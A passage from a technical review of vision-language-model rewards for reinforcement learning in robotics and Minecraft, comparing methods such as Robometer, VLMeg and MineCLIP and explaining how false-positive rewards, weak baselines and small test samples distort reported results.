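Robometer also helped improve π0, a general-purpose robot policy, on a real robot. It supplied a reward at each step and ended the episode when it detected success. After 10,000 steps, or about 45 minutes, the success rate had risen from 20% to 85%. With the smaller RoboReward model, it reached 55%. RoboReward often gave the highest score when the robot picked up the wrong object, which ended the episode early and rewarded the mistake.

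On a two-stage task, a VLM split the instruction into parts, and Robometer determined when the robot could move on to the next part. The success rate rose from 20% to 70% with Robometer but stayed at 20% with RoboReward.

### VLMeg's choice of one frame to judge

Robometer and RoboReward required large amounts of training data. Liu and colleagues argue that training a VLM to predict reward values is the wrong approach because VLMs are naturally better at answering questions about images. Training also rules out the strongest closed models. They also say that trained reward models can improve a policy that already works but are poor at guiding one that starts from scratch. Their system, VLMeg, asks an unmodified GPT-5.5 only whether the robot has succeeded.

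Before reinforcement learning starts, VLMeg uses three to five videos of experts doing the task to fine-tune a model that generates video from a starting image. It also trains a small image encoder on the same videos. Each episode then goes as follows:

1. The video model takes the first camera image and generates a video of the robot completing the task from there.
2. As the robot acts, the encoder compares each camera image with the later frames of this video. If the cosine similarity never reaches 0.95, the episode counts as a failure, and GPT-5.5 isn't called.
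3. Otherwise, once the episode is over, the system selects the camera image with the highest similarity, called the key observation.
4. GPT-5.5 receives the first image, the last frame of the generated video and the key observation. It answers 1 if the key observation shows the completed task and 0 if it does not.
5. Every step of the episode receives 10 times this answer, plus an exploration reward.

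The exploration reward guides the robot before it first succeeds. The robot receives this reward for becoming more similar to a target frame in the generated video, and the target moves forward each time the robot gets close enough. The robot also receives a bonus when it matches a frame further along than any it has matched before.

Liu and colleagues explain the choice of key observation with a test on images of a robot turning a tap, half showing a success and half a failure. When the robot arm was in nearly the same position as in the expert's final frame, the VLM judged all 20 images correctly. Without the reference pictures, its accuracy on the same images was 42%. When the arm was in a different position, the VLM recognised only 20% of the successes and 80% of the failures. It answered "success" equally often for both, so its answers didn't distinguish them. The test is tiny, but it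 shows why the last frame of an episode can be a bad choice even when nothing blocks the view.

VLMeg searches the whole episode for a good frame, but the VLM, GPT-5.5, receives only three images. From these it can't determine whether the robot broke something along the way or closed the tap and then opened it again.

The team compared VLMeg on 12 simulated tasks with VLAC, RoboReward, Robometer, Robo-Dopamine and a version of Robo-Dopamine fine-tuned on the same expert videos. Training lasted 300,000 steps for all but the hardest task. VLMeg did best on every task, and its lead was largest where the robot had to handle an object precisely. Fine-tuning helped Robo-Dopamine on some tasks but made it worse on others, including closing the door.

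This comparison does not show whether detecting success is better than predicting a reward. Only VLMeg had an exploration reward. For all the others except Robometer, the team also took a single score for each episode and gave it to every step. VLAC and Robo-Dopamine are designed to measure progress from moment to moment, so this removed their main advantage. Robometer kept its rewards during the episode, but its agents used a different learning algorithm. A fairer test would replace GPT-5.5's answer with RoboReward's grade and leave the rest of VLMeg unchanged.

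When VLMeg used only its exploration reward, robots could get a high reward by copying the expert's arm movements without moving the object, but they learned too slowly from GPT-5.5's verdicts alone. Asking GPT-5.5 about the last frame of every episode led to more queries, less accurate answers and lower success rates. GPT-5.5 and GPT-4.1 both gave much better results than an open VLM with 8 billion parameters.

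These findings are compatible with those of Lee and colleagues, who found in their experiment that yes/no judgements from a small trained model were a poor reward, while accurate ones worked well. VLMeg gets more accurate judgements by using a stronger model and asking it an easier question.

The same method would be hard to use for building in Minecraft because the camera moves with the agent and a good shelter may look nothing like the one in the generated video. An agent could finish its shelter without reaching a similarity of 0.95, in which case GPT-5.5 would never judge it.

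### Choosing by task length and query cost

The cost of a judge depends mainly on how often the system calls it. A million training steps with 500-step episodes make 2,000 episodes:

| Output | Model calls |
|---|---|
| One verdict or grade per episode | 2,000 |
| Five verdicts per episode, to take a vote | 10,000 |
| Progress for all frames in one call, as in GVL | 2,000 |
| Progress every 16 steps, as the agent acts | 62,500 |
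| Progress at every step, as the agent acts | 1,000,000 |

A call that includes a whole video takes more compute, though. If each step is one game tick, a 500-step episode lasts 25 seconds. Sampling four frames per second gives 100 images per episode, or 200,000 across 2,000 episodes. That is twice as many as in the 50,000 image pairs that Chen and colleagues' system labels over the same number of steps. Sampling one frame per second would reduce the total to 50,000 but miss more short events.

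For a short task that the agent can already do some of the time, a yes/no verdict takes the least compute and may be enough. Wang and colleagues used such verdicts to train robot policies inside a model that generates video of the likely results of the robot's actions. An unmodified Qwen3-VL judged each video five times, and an attempt counted as a success only if at least four of the answers were yes. If the judge wrongly accepted a failed attempt 20% of the time and its errors were independent, this vote would reduce the rate to 0.7%. Repeated answers about the same video tend to share errors, so the real benefit is smaller. On four real robot tasks, the average success rate rose from 50.0% to 71.7%.

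The team also compared this judge with Robometer's success output on four groups of simulated tasks. These are the success rates after training:

| Tasks | Average length in steps | Before training | Qwen3-VL | Robometer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New arrangements | 164 | 54.6% | 64.0% | 68.4% |
| New objects | 208 | 46.4% | 46.0% | 50.0% |
| New goals | 212 | 52.2% | 56.8% | 61.8% |
| Long tasks | 472 | 20.2% | 30.8% | 22.0% |

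Robometer did slightly better on the three groups of shorter tasks, although its training data had included these tasks. Qwen3-VL did clearly better on the long ones. Qwen3-VL judged each video as a whole, while Robometer checked it in short stretches and accepted the attempt as soon as one stretch looked like a success. This may explain the difference on long tasks, since a longer video gave Robometer more chances to wrongly accept a failed attempt.

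When successes are rare but partial successes are common, a grade is more useful than a pass/fail judgment. Eight failed attempts with grades from 1 to 4 still give the agent something to learn from, with the same number of model calls. An agent that starts from scratch and gets a grade of 1 every time needs guidance within the episode. A progress value for each frame can provide this, preferably as a potential-based bonus alongside a separate success check.

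For long tasks, the two-stage experiment with Robometer suggests splitting the task and judging each part separately. For a shelter, the questions might be whether the agent has enough planks, whether the walls are complete and whether there is a roof. Each verdict covers a shorter stretch of play, and the agent receives its first reward long before it finishes the shelter. However, splitting the task also assumes one way of doing it, so an agent that digs its shelter into a hillside would fail the first question if it never collected planks.

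## Testing a reward for errors that the agent will exploit

When Jiang and colleagues trained an agent to hunt chickens in Minecraft with the official MineCLIP reward, it learned to keep looking at the sky. They concluded that this view must earn a high MineCLIP score, and blamed the poorly matched videos and texts in MineCLIP's training data. The agent didn't learn to kill a chicken in any of the four runs. The success bonus was large enough to make hunting the best policy, but an agent that keeps looking at the sky is unlikely to discover the bonus.

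A reward can be right about most episodes and still contain errors that the agent exploits. Training changes the policy in whatever direction raises the reward, so if the vision-language model scores a rare view too highly, the agent can end up seeing that view more than any other.

### False positives early in training

Suppose a judge watches whole episodes and rewards those it considers successful. It recognises 90% of successes and wrongly accepts 5% of failures. Out of 1,000 episodes, it would reward the following:

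| Agent's success rate | Successes rewarded | Failures rewarded | Share of rewards that are deserved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 18 of 20 | 49 of 980 | 27% |
| 10% | 90 of 100 | 45 of 900 | 67% |
| 50% | 450 of 500 | 25 of 500 | 95% |

In the top row, the judge classifies about 95% of episodes correctly, yet almost three-quarters of its rewards go to failures. If it recognised every success, the share of rewards that go to successes would rise only from 27% to 29%. If it instead accepted 1% of failures rather than 5%, that share would rise to 65%.

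The harm also depends on which failures the judge accepts. If it accepts one in twenty at random, a success still earns 18 times as much on average as a failure, and the agent can slowly learn from the difference. If the agent looks at the sky in 49 of the 980 failed episodes and the judge accepts exactly those, the error rate is still one in twenty, but looking at the sky earns a reward every time, while succeeding earns one 90% of the time. The agent also looks at the sky more than twice as often as it succeeds, so training is likely to favour looking at the sky.

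### A stricter instruction for the judge

Gumbsch, Barcellona and colleagues (2026), in *From Demonstrations to Rewards*, saw a similar failure with a simulated robot arm. They asked Qwen3-VL whether the arm had completed an assembly task with a nut, and used the answer as the only reward. The reward rose during training, but the arm never completed the task. Qwen3-VL often reported success when the arm had only picked up the nut.

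Their remedy is to rewrite the instruction before training starts. They take a few successful demonstrations, three for each simulated task, and make clips that run from the start of each one to every possible stopping point. A clip that stops early shows an unfinished task, so the VLM should reject it. A second VLM looks at examples of the judge's mistakes and proposes a new instruction. The system keeps the new version if it increases

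share of unfinished clips rejected + 0.01 × share of finished clips accepted

and repeats this 100 times. The small weight makes avoiding false positives almost the only aim. An instruction that leads the VLM to reject everything would already score 1.00 out of a possible 1.01, and the search rarely recovers once it finds one. The team therefore ran several searches and kept the best result.

On a task with a can, the VLM accepted all the finished clips and 26.1% of the unfinished ones when given the original instruction. With the final instruction, it accepted 68.8% of the finished clips and none of the unfinished ones. The robot learned the task much better with the final instruction, even though the VLM now missed almost a third of the successes. When a real robot had to put a lid on a pot, the final instruction worked about as well as a hand-written success check. These training results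 are stronger evidence than the 0% false positive rate, because the team measured that rate on the same demonstrations it had used to choose the instruction.

Stricter instructions do not always help. Wang and colleagues, who trained robot policies inside a video-generating model, found that prompts with detailed criteria did worse than a plain question because they caused too many real successes to be rejected.

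### Noisy rewards in three games

*The Dark Side of Rich Rewards* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2024) compared the harm from false positives with the harm from missed successes in three games: Crafter, which resembles a two-dimensional Minecraft; the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge; and Minigrid, in which the agent visits objects in a set order. The researchers fine-tuned CLIP on expert play and rewarded agents for matching a list of written instructions, one at a time.

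Each score in the table combines the success rates for all the subtasks in a game. The novelty bonus rewards an agent for reaching unfamiliar states. BiMI, described below, is the team's remedy.

| Added reward | Montezuma's Revenge | Minigrid | Crafter |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.151 | 24.9 | 16.8 |
| Novelty bonus | 0.174 | 55.5 | 19.7 |
| CLIP, single frames | 0.142 | 12.4 | 9.4 |
| CLIP with BiMI | 0.162 | 37.5 | 8.0 |
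| CLIP with BiMI, plus novelty bonus | 0.267 | 57.7 | 11.0 |

Agents did worse with the plain CLIP reward than with no added reward in every game, though only slightly in Montezuma's Revenge. To find out why, Huang and colleagues altered matching pairs of videos and instructions. They played videos backwards, put "do not" in front of instructions, swapped the order of two tasks and cut off the second task. In the altered pairs, the videos no longer fulfilled the instructions, but the scores stayed high, even though the team had included similar pairs in the fine-tuning. In Montezuma's Revenge, agents received rewards for falling off cliffs.

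The team then replaced CLIP with a reward computed from the character's true position, so that they could add errors deliberately. All the agents in this table also had a novelty bonus:

| Position-based reward | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 100% |
| Correct | 100% |
| Small rewards for getting near each target | 73.3% |
| Rewards for later instructions before earlier ones are complete | 16.7% |

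With the last reward, agents kept heading for the exit without first collecting the key needed to open it. Huang and colleagues conclude that false positives do more harm than missed successes, since an agent with no position-based reward is like one whose judge misses every success. However, the novelty bonus alone was enough to solve this task. Without the bonus, agents always failed if they had no position-based reward and always succeeded if they had the correct one. Missed successes can therefore be just as damaging as false positives when an agent has no other guidance.

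BiMI makes the CLIP reward more cautious. For each instruction, the agent can earn a single reward of

r = max(b − f, 0)

where b is 1 if the match score is above a threshold and 0 otherwise, and f is the share of steps at which the previous version of the policy exceeded that threshold. If the score is above the threshold 30% of the time, the reward falls to 0.7, on the assumption that such a common signal is less trustworthy. The team sets the threshold so that about 90% of correct examples pass. This limits missed successes, but it does not guarantee a low rate of false positives.

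The remedy tripled the score in Minigrid but lowered it in Crafter, where agents have to repeat actions such as drinking water and the formula penalises frequent signals. Combining the remedy with the novelty bonus clearly beat the bonus alone only in Montezuma's Revenge.

Huang and colleagues also warn that a good result on test data can be misleading. In Crafter, 98% of their model's positive verdicts on test examples were correct, but agents trained with it still did badly. Huang and colleagues attribute this to false positives in situations the test data did not cover. Crafter is weak evidence for this because the fixed list of instructions also held the agents back. For example, it did not include what to do when a zombie attacks.

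### Precision and recall on recorded episodes

Precision and recall describe a judge's errors on recorded episodes. Precision is the share of accepted episodes that are real successes, and recall is the share of real successes that the judge accepts. Wang and colleagues measured both for Qwen3-VL and Robometer on about 10,000 recorded episodes from each of their four groups of simulated tasks from the LIBERO benchmark. Comparing these results with the training gains shows whether the judge that did better on recorded episodes was also better for training.

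The next table shows two of the groups. The gains are percentage-point changes in success rate after training inside the team's video model. The adapted version of that model had also learned from ten demonstrations of the new tasks.

| Tasks | Judge | Precision | Recall | Gain, original video model | Gain, adapted video model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New objects | Qwen3-VL | 90.6% | 91.8% | −0.4 | +10.0 |
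| New objects | Robometer | 94.3% | 94.8% | +3.6 | +18.4 |
| New goals | Qwen3-VL | 61.1% | 24.5% | +4.6 | +6.0 |
| New goals | Robometer | 27.5% | 8.9% | +9.6 | +1.0 |

For new objects, the judge with the better test results also gave larger training gains. For new goals, Robometer was much less accurate on the recorded episodes, yet it led to the larger gain with the original video model. Test accuracy and training gains may have differed because the recorded episodes came from the simulator, while training used generated videos. With new objects and the original video model, even an accurate judge helped little because the generated videos were poor.

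Precision also depends on the share of test episodes that are successes. If half were, Qwen3-VL's results for new objects would imply that it accepts about 9.5% of failures. For an agent that succeeds 2% of the time, the same judge would have a precision of only 16%. A researcher should therefore measure the share of failures that the judge accepts and calculate its precision at the agent's initial success rate.

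Some false successes in this system existed only in the generated video. To catch them, Wang and colleagues generated a second video from the same actions with different random noise, and discarded the attempt if Qwen3-VL rejected the second video. With the original video model, this check raised the average success rate over all four groups from 49.4% to 52.3%. The check would not catch a mistake that Qwen3-VL makes when judging both videos.

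### Better retrieval but worse hunting

A standard test for models like MineCLIP is retrieval, which means finding the text that belongs to a video among thousands of others, or the reverse. Jiang and colleagues trained MineCLIP on two versions of their cleaned data. One version favoured clips in which the thing named in the text looked large, and the other selected clips only by how well the whole video matched the text. Neither used the swaps that distinguish CLIP4MC. Retrieval is the share of cases in which the model's first choice was correct:

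| Clips selected by | Video to text | Text to video | Cow hunting, 500,000 steps | Cow hunting, 1 million steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Size of target | 12.4% | 13.1% | 15.6 ± 8.7% | 17.3 ± 10.6% |
| Overall match | 12.7% | 14.1% | 0.7 ± 0.7% | 12.1 ± 12.0% |

Selecting by overall match gave slightly better retrieval but much worse hunting halfway through training. By the end, the runs varied too much to show a clear difference. A model can do well at retrieval by telling a clip about cows from one about furnaces. But an agent chasing a cow needs the model to score a nearby cow higher than a distant one, which retrieval does not require.

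Retrieval was still somewhat informative as a test. A model trained on randomly chosen clips had the worst retrieval results, and agents trained with it hunted cows successfully in only 4.0% of episodes. For shearing sheep, the data that gave better retrieval results was also slightly better for training agents.

### When success and a specific failure rise together

Researchers often trust a reward model if it separates successes from failures and the agent's success rate rises during training. Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *CriticHack*, describe a case that passes both checks. A simulated robot had to open the middle drawer of a cabinet whose upper drawer was already partly open. The team trained it on Robometer's estimate of the probability of success and, for comparison, on the simulator's own measure of completion:

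| Reward | Opened the middle drawer | Failed and opened the upper drawer |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 17.2% | 14.1% |
| Robometer | 27.4% | 25.0% |
| Simulator | 31.1% | 15.7% |

The same thing happened on a real robot, where training with Robometer raised the rate of wrong-drawer failures from 8.3% to 24.2%.

Before training, a randomly chosen success had an 85% chance of scoring higher than a randomly chosen failure. Against wrong-drawer failures alone, the chance was only 54%. In most other failures the robot made little progress, so Robometer scored them low. These easy cases dominate the overall figure, which obscures how poorly Robometer separates successes from wrong-drawer failures.

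A simplified model of training explains why both outcomes became more common. Suppose training maximises the reward but includes a penalty for moving away from the original policy. The best new policy then multiplies the original probability of each episode by a factor proportional to

exp(r ÷ β)

where r is the episode's reward and β is the strength of the penalty. If the penalty is strong, an outcome becomes more common whenever its average reward is above the average for all episodes. Robometer's average was 0.64 for successes, 0.61 for wrong-drawer failures and 0.32 overall, so both outcomes should increase. With β = 0.5 and a single average reward for each outcome, the formula predicts about 30% successes and 23% wrong-drawer failures, close to what happened.

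Luo and colleagues turned this into a check that a researcher can run before training. The researcher records episodes from the untrained policy, labels each kind of failure and computes its average reward. If a failure scores above the average of the outcomes it could replace, training will probably make it more common. The check took 120 to 512 episodes, compared with 5,040 for one training run. Its predictions were correct in all nine of the team's comparisons, and the team made seven of them before training. Three of the comparisons used different arrangements of a task in which a robot had to stack a red cube on a block and leave a decoy cube alone. In one arrangement, the check predicted that the robot would stack the decoy more often, and the share of episodes in which it did so rose from 20% to 69%. In the other two, that share fell to zero.

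The team also found a fix for training in simulation. After each episode, the system puts every object that the instruction does not name back where it started, renders the images again and has Robometer score the new images. On the untrained policy's episodes, wrong-drawer failures then scored 0.19 on average, below the overall average of 0.27. Training with this reward raised the success rate by 14.1 points and wrong-drawer failures by only 1.9. The method needs control over the simulator, and it would not suit a goal like "build a shelter", which does not name the blocks the agent has to move.

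### The case for data on bad behaviour

Luo and colleagues recommend training reward models on videos in which a robot performs the right action on the wrong object. Tian and colleagues argue more broadly that current robot reward models give over-optimistic scores because there are too few recordings of failures, which researchers usually discard. They call for large public collections of these recordings.

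Their evidence comes from 723 real robot tasks with two to six attempts each, which people had scored. They gave GVL, a method that prompts a VLM to estimate progress, three kinds of information about failures:

- Written descriptions of common failures made little difference.
- Descriptions with images from real failures improved its ranking of attempts by about 8% on simple tasks such as picking up and pushing objects.
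- Adding a reward for each moment of a failed attempt improved the ranking by about 10% on pouring and tool use, the hardest tasks.

Nobody had written such moment-by-moment rewards, so the team used GVL to score each pair of attempts ten times and kept a set of scores that agreed with the human preference.

The gains may be somewhat overstated, because the failure descriptions came from people's comments on the same tasks the team used for testing. The team also tested on only 30 pouring tasks and 47 tool-use tasks. The team measured only how well GVL ranked attempts and did not train a robot on the improved rewards.

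The strongest objection to collecting failures is that no collection can cover every way to fail, especially when some failures are dangerous to record. Critics would instead train reward models to estimate their own uncertainty. Tian and colleagues reply that successes alone can't show how often a model accepts failures. This is a good reason to collect some failures, but it does not show that a practical number would be enough, since training can lead an agent to failures that nobody has recorded. Luo and colleagues' check partly addresses this by using failures from the policy that is about to be trained. Gumbsch and colleagues also show that using the parts of successful attempts before the task is complete can remove many false positives, although these examples would not teach a judge to reject an attempt that involves the wrong drawer.

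### A procedure for testing a reward

Milking a cow in Minecraft is a convenient task for trying out these tests, because the simulator can confirm the right answers:

1. Collect near misses. Record episodes from the untrained policy and stage some others, in which the agent watches the cow, hits it, or fills the bucket with water. Compare the average reward for each kind of failure with the average for all episodes. Also count how many failures the reward accepts. If it accepts none out of 300, the true rate is probably below 1%.
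2. Reword the goal. A paraphrase such as "fill the bucket with milk from the cow" should hardly change the score, while "shear a sheep" or "do not milk the cow" should lower it. This test would have exposed the problem with the drawers. When Luo and colleagues changed the instruction to name the upper drawer, Robometer still gave higher scores to episodes in which the robot opened the middle one.
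3. Play successful videos backwards. A bucket that goes from full to empty should not earn a reward for milking. This test does not apply to rewards that score single images, or to goals that look much the same in reverse, such as walking around a tree.
4. Watch the highest-scoring episodes during training. Every 100,000 steps, for example, watch the ten episodes with the highest VLM reward and ten chosen at random. The top ten show which errors training may be about to make more common, and the random ones show which are common already. Anyone watching the chicken hunter would have noticed the sky within seconds.
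5. Keep one judge out of training. Have it assess a sample of episodes from each stage, and stop if the VLM reward keeps rising while this judge finds no improvement. It should count specific failures, such as killing the cow, as well as successes. For milking, the simulator can do this, but a creative task needs a person. A second VLM is a weaker choice because it may make the same mistakes. RoboReward and Robometer both started from Qwen3-VL models, and training on either one made the robot open the wrong drawer more often. The researcher also should not use this judge to choose prompts or checkpoints, because its errors would then influence the result too.

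## Comparing reward methods

Published success rates are a poor guide to which reward method is better. Three teams trained agents with the same MineCLIP model on the same four Minecraft tasks, and their success rates on two of the tasks differ by more than 70 percentage points.

### MineCLIP's results in three papers

The 2022 figures below come from Fan and colleagues, who built MineCLIP. Jiang and colleagues, whose final paper appeared in 2024, and Chen and colleagues, in 2026, used it as a baseline for their own methods. The table gives success rates in per cent, with the spread between training runs as each paper reports it:

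| Task | 2022 | 2024 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Milk a cow | 64.5 ± 37.1 | 84.1 ± 0.5 | 31 ± 9 |
| Hunt a cow | 83.5 ± 7.1 | 11.6 ± 11.1 | 9 ± 8 |
| Shear a sheep | 12.1 ± 9.1 | 73.2 ± 1.8 | 20 ± 0 |
| Combat a spider | 80.5 ± 13.0 | 82.7 ± 2.5 | 11 ± 9 |

The set-ups differ in many ways:

| | 2022 | 2024 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MineCLIP reward | Match probability minus chance | The same, times 0.1 | Raw match score |
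| Success bonus | Yes | 100 | None |
| Self-imitation | Yes | No | No |
| Prompt for shearing | "shear a sheep" | "shear a sheep in plains with shears" | "shear a sheep" |
| Agent's inputs | Screen, compass, position, nearby blocks | The same, plus its last action and the type of terrain | Last four screen images |
| Tasks per agent | Four | One | One |
| Test | 200 episodes for each of 3 runs | Last five checkpoints of 4 runs | 5 episodes at the best checkpoint of each of 3 runs |

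No team tested all of these choices one at a time, so nobody knows how much each one matters. Comparing the papers still rules out some explanations.

Chen and colleagues warn that their results are not directly comparable with the original results because they left out self-imitation. But Jiang and colleagues left it out too, and their agents did better than the original agents at milking and shearing and about as well against spiders. The lack of self-imitation therefore can't by itself explain Chen and colleagues' low 2026 results on those three tasks. It may matter for hunting, where both later teams got poor results, because an agent early in training rarely catches a fleeing cow, and self-imitation lets it learn from the same success many times.

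The missing success bonus is a more likely cause of the 2026 drop. Without a bonus, an agent gains nothing by killing a spider. The dead spider also soon disappears from the screen, which probably lowers the match score. An agent in full diamond armour can survive next to a spider for a long time, so the reward may even have favoured leaving it alive. In the same paper, agents that received only the success reward killed the spider in 84% of episodes, compared with 11% for MineCLIP.

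The raw score may have made this worse. Unlike the formula used in 2022 and 2024, it has no cut-off at chance level, so a frame that matches every Minecraft text fairly well still gets a reward.

The bonus also makes the 2024 results harder to interpret. The official MineCLIP, a retrained MineCLIP and CLIP4MC all reached 84% or 85% at milking. Jiang and colleagues conclude that MineCLIP's reward is already good enough for easy tasks, but the agents may have learned mostly from the bonus of 100. They report no agents trained on the bonus alone, which would have shown which explanation is right. They also varied the weight of the VLM reward for milking and for hunting cows, and 0.1 worked better than 1 or 0.01 in five of six cases.

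Shearing improved from 12.1% to 73.2% between 2022 and 2024, probably because the task became easier. The 2022 agent had to learn four tasks among distractor animals, while each 2024 agent learned only one. The 2024 agents also had memory, so they could in principle keep track of a sheep that had left the screen, whereas the 2026 agents had only their last four images. The longer prompts used in 2024 may also have helped, but nobody tested this.

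### Ordinary CLIP against MineCLIP

Comparisons within a paper avoid most of these problems, but they can still contradict each other. In 2022, agents trained with ordinary CLIP never succeeded at any of the four tasks. In 2026, they did better than MineCLIP's agents on three of them:

| Task | MineCLIP, 2022 | CLIP, 2022 | MineCLIP, 2026 | CLIP, 2026 | Success reward only, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
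| Milk a cow | 64.5% | 0% | 31% | 37% | 37% |
| Shear a sheep | 12.1% | 0% | 20% | 40% | 47% |
| Hunt a cow | 83.5% | 0% | 9% | 2% | 15% |
| Combat a spider | 80.5% | 0% | 11% | 59% | 84% |

The last column shows that neither model beat the plain success reward on any task in 2026. Both worked badly, so the difference between them is not good evidence that training on Minecraft videos makes a VLM worse at giving rewards. Unlike the other two rewards, the success reward relies on the simulator.

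The two rewards probably also differed in scale. Chen and colleagues used CLIP's cosine similarity, which can't exceed 1, as one reward and MineCLIP's raw output as the other. In models of this kind, the raw output is usually a similarity multiplied by a large constant. They kept nearly all of PPO's default settings for both. A learning algorithm that works well with small rewards can become unstable with large ones, so scaling both rewards to the same range would have made the test fairer. The CLIP model was also larger, with 430 million parameters to MineCLIP's 160 million.

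Every Minecraft agent in the 2026 paper used MineCLIP's image encoder to process the screen, including those trained with CLIP's reward. The "CLIP" column therefore reports results for CLIP's reward combined with visual features learned partly from Minecraft videos.

### When a test finds no difference

Fan and colleagues called MineCLIP and their hand-written dense reward comparable because a statistical test across eight tasks gave a p-value of 0.40, but the same data may fit a large difference just as well.

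Across eight tasks, MineCLIP's success rate averaged 7.4 points below that of the hand-written reward. The differences varied between tasks with a standard deviation of 23.2 points, so the standard error of the average is 23.2 ÷ √8, or 8.2 points. The 95% confidence interval therefore runs from about 27 points worse to 12 points better, which is too wide to show whether writing a dense reward by hand is worthwhile.

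To show that two rewards are about equally good, a researcher has to choose a margin in advance, such as 10 points, and check that the interval for the difference between the rewards lies within it. The usual test uses a 90% interval, which here runs from −23 to +8 and so extends beyond a 10-point margin. If the differences between tasks stayed as large as they were in 2022, the researcher would need nearly 50 tasks for a good chance of passing, even if the two rewards were equal on average.

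### Five test episodes per run

Chen and colleagues reported each agent's best checkpoint, which inflates the results because each checkpoint got only five test episodes. If an agent's true success rate is 50% at each of 20 checkpoints, its best checkpoint will score 89% on average. If the true rate is 5%, the best checkpoint will almost always succeed at least once in five episodes, giving a reported rate of 20% or more. This could explain MineCLIP's result of 20 ± 0 for shearing.

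Chen and colleagues picked the best checkpoint for every method, but this helps some methods more than others. An agent that succeeds some of the time can gain 40 points, while one that always fails or always succeeds gains nothing.

In addition, 18 of the 24 Minecraft averages in the table, including VLM-AR3L's 95% at milking, can't come from the stated 15 episodes if each episode either succeeds or fails. The appendix does not explain this, so readers can't tell how precise the figures are.

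The paper also labels its spreads as standard errors, when they are almost certainly standard deviations. CLIP's result for sweeping a cube into a hole is 67 ± 47, which matches two runs at 100% and one at 0%. Those runs have a standard deviation of 47 and a standard error of 33. If the spreads are standard deviations, RL-VLM-F's 50 ± 32 at milking has a standard error of about 23.

VLM-AR3L still has an advantage over RL-VLM-F despite these faults. It led by 23 to 45 points on the four Minecraft tasks, and the paired test that Fan and colleagues used gives a p-value of about 0.01 for these differences. Its lead on all four tasks is better evidence than a lead on any one of them, though the tasks are very similar and all take place in one world.

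Fan and colleagues recommend 100 test episodes per task. For an agent that succeeds half of the time, 100 episodes give a standard error of 5 percentage points, while five episodes give 22. But extra episodes can't make up for too few training runs. In 2022, milking results had a standard deviation of 37 points between runs, so the average of three runs has a standard error of about 21 points, no matter how many episodes each agent plays.

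### Testing agents in unfamiliar worlds

Agents in the 2026 comparison were trained and tested in the same world, so a reward that taught an agent to rely on the look of one landscape would do as well there as one that taught a general skill.

Fan and colleagues tested their MineCLIP agents without further training in 27 combinations of new terrain, weather and lighting. The success rate for milking stayed at about 65%, but the rate for hunting cows fell from 83.5% to 55.9% and the rate for fighting spiders from 80.5% to 62.1%. The team also trained agents by imitation, with ordinary CLIP as the image encoder. Their success rate at milking fell from 90.0% to 29.2%, so an agent that does better in familiar conditions can do worse in new ones. Because the two groups differed in both encoder and training method, the results do not show how much the reward contributed.

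### Weak baselines and missing rivals

Chen and colleagues state that VLM-AR3L even surpasses carefully designed human rewards. These are the success rates behind that claim:

| Task | VLM-AR3L | Hand-written dense reward |
|---|---|---|
| Milk a cow | 95% | 38% |
| Shear a sheep | 70% | 67% |
| Hunt a cow | 52% | 58% |
| Combat a spider | 85% | 99% |

The claim is based mainly on the milking task, where the dense reward did no better than the success reward alone (37%), which makes it a poor example of careful human design. MineCLIP's agents reached 84.1% at the same task in 2024 with a different set-up, so 38% is not the limit for this kind of agent. The comparison would be fairer if as much effort went into tuning the dense reward's weights as went into the new method.

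The paper also leaves out three competing methods and gives a reason for each:

- FuRL combines a VLM's score with a reward from the environment, which Chen and colleagues count as privileged information. This is a fair reason to keep it out of the main ranking, but they could have listed it alongside the hand-written rewards, which use privileged information too.
- RoboCLIP did poorly in the RL-VLM-F paper. However, that paper tested it on robot tasks, so its performance in Minecraft remains unknown.
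- CLIP4MC's trained model is not public, so an identical reproduction was impossible.

CLIP4MC is the most important omission from VLM-AR3L's comparison because Jiang and colleagues designed it for these tasks, and it more than tripled MineCLIP's success rate at hunting cows. They released their code, dataset and training settings, so another team could have trained a close equivalent. The comparison also omits Jiang and Lu's focal reward, which needs only the official MineCLIP. VLM-AR3L is the best of the methods in its own comparison, but nobody has tested it against the two strongest similarity-based rewards for hunting.

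### Judging goals without a success check

For creative tasks, a comparison needs a judge as well as a set of agents. Fan and colleagues used MineCLIP itself. They averaged its reward over an episode and counted the episode as a success if the average was above a threshold. To test this judge, people collected 100 successful and 100 failed episodes for each of four tasks. The table shows the F1 score, which combines precision and recall into one number:

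| Task | MineCLIP, attention | MineCLIP, averaging | Ordinary CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find a Nether portal | 98.7 | 100.0 | 48.7 |
| Find an ocean | 100.0 | 100.0 | 98.4 |
| Dig a hole | 99.4 | 100.0 | 80.6 |
| Lay a carpet | 97.4 | 98.4 | 54.1 |

With equal numbers of successes and failures, a judge that accepts every episode gets an F1 score of 67. CLIP scores lower than that for portals and carpets. MineCLIP's lowest score, 97.4, corresponds to about five mistakes in 200 episodes.

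These results are good, but they do not rule out errors that agents learn to exploit during training. Testing for such errors would require people to label episodes from the trained agents.

An experiment by Jiang and colleagues shows how the choice of judge can favour one method. They trained one agent to dig a hole with CLIP4MC's reward and another with MineCLIP's, then scored both with MineCLIP. As the team expected, the MineCLIP agent scored higher because it had trained to increase that score, so the result does not show which agent dug better holes. The CLIP4MC agent scored far above one that acted at random, so it had learned something relevant. The team also could not reproduce the success rates Fan and colleagues had reported, because Fan and colleagues had not given the thresholds for their judge. Jiang's team instead plotted the success rate for a range of thresholds, which is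 a good solution when nobody knows the right one.

Human judges avoid this bias. BASALT, a competition with four open-ended Minecraft tasks, has people watch recordings of two agents and choose the one that did better, so the judges do not have to agree on an exact definition of a good house. However, this method needs many comparisons. If people really prefer one agent 60% of the time, it takes about 200 independent comparisons to have a good chance of showing that it is better.

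With many agents, it helps to combine the comparisons into one number for each. SkillForge reports Elo ratings, the system known from chess. If agent A's rating is d points above agent B's, the predicted chance that A wins is

1 ÷ (1 + 10^(−d ÷ 400))

A lead of 100 Elo points means a 64% chance of winning, but Elo ratings only compare agents with each other. If every agent in the pool fails to build a shelter, the one that fails least badly still gets the highest rating. Researchers who report ratings should therefore also report how often people considered the task complete.

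The MCU benchmark, which has more than 800 Minecraft tasks, uses VLMs as judges. VLM judges cost much less than human judges and can score every episode. They are riskier when the agents were also trained on a VLM's reward, since the two models may make the same mistakes. Having people score a sample of episodes from each method would show whether the VLM judge scores one method too highly.

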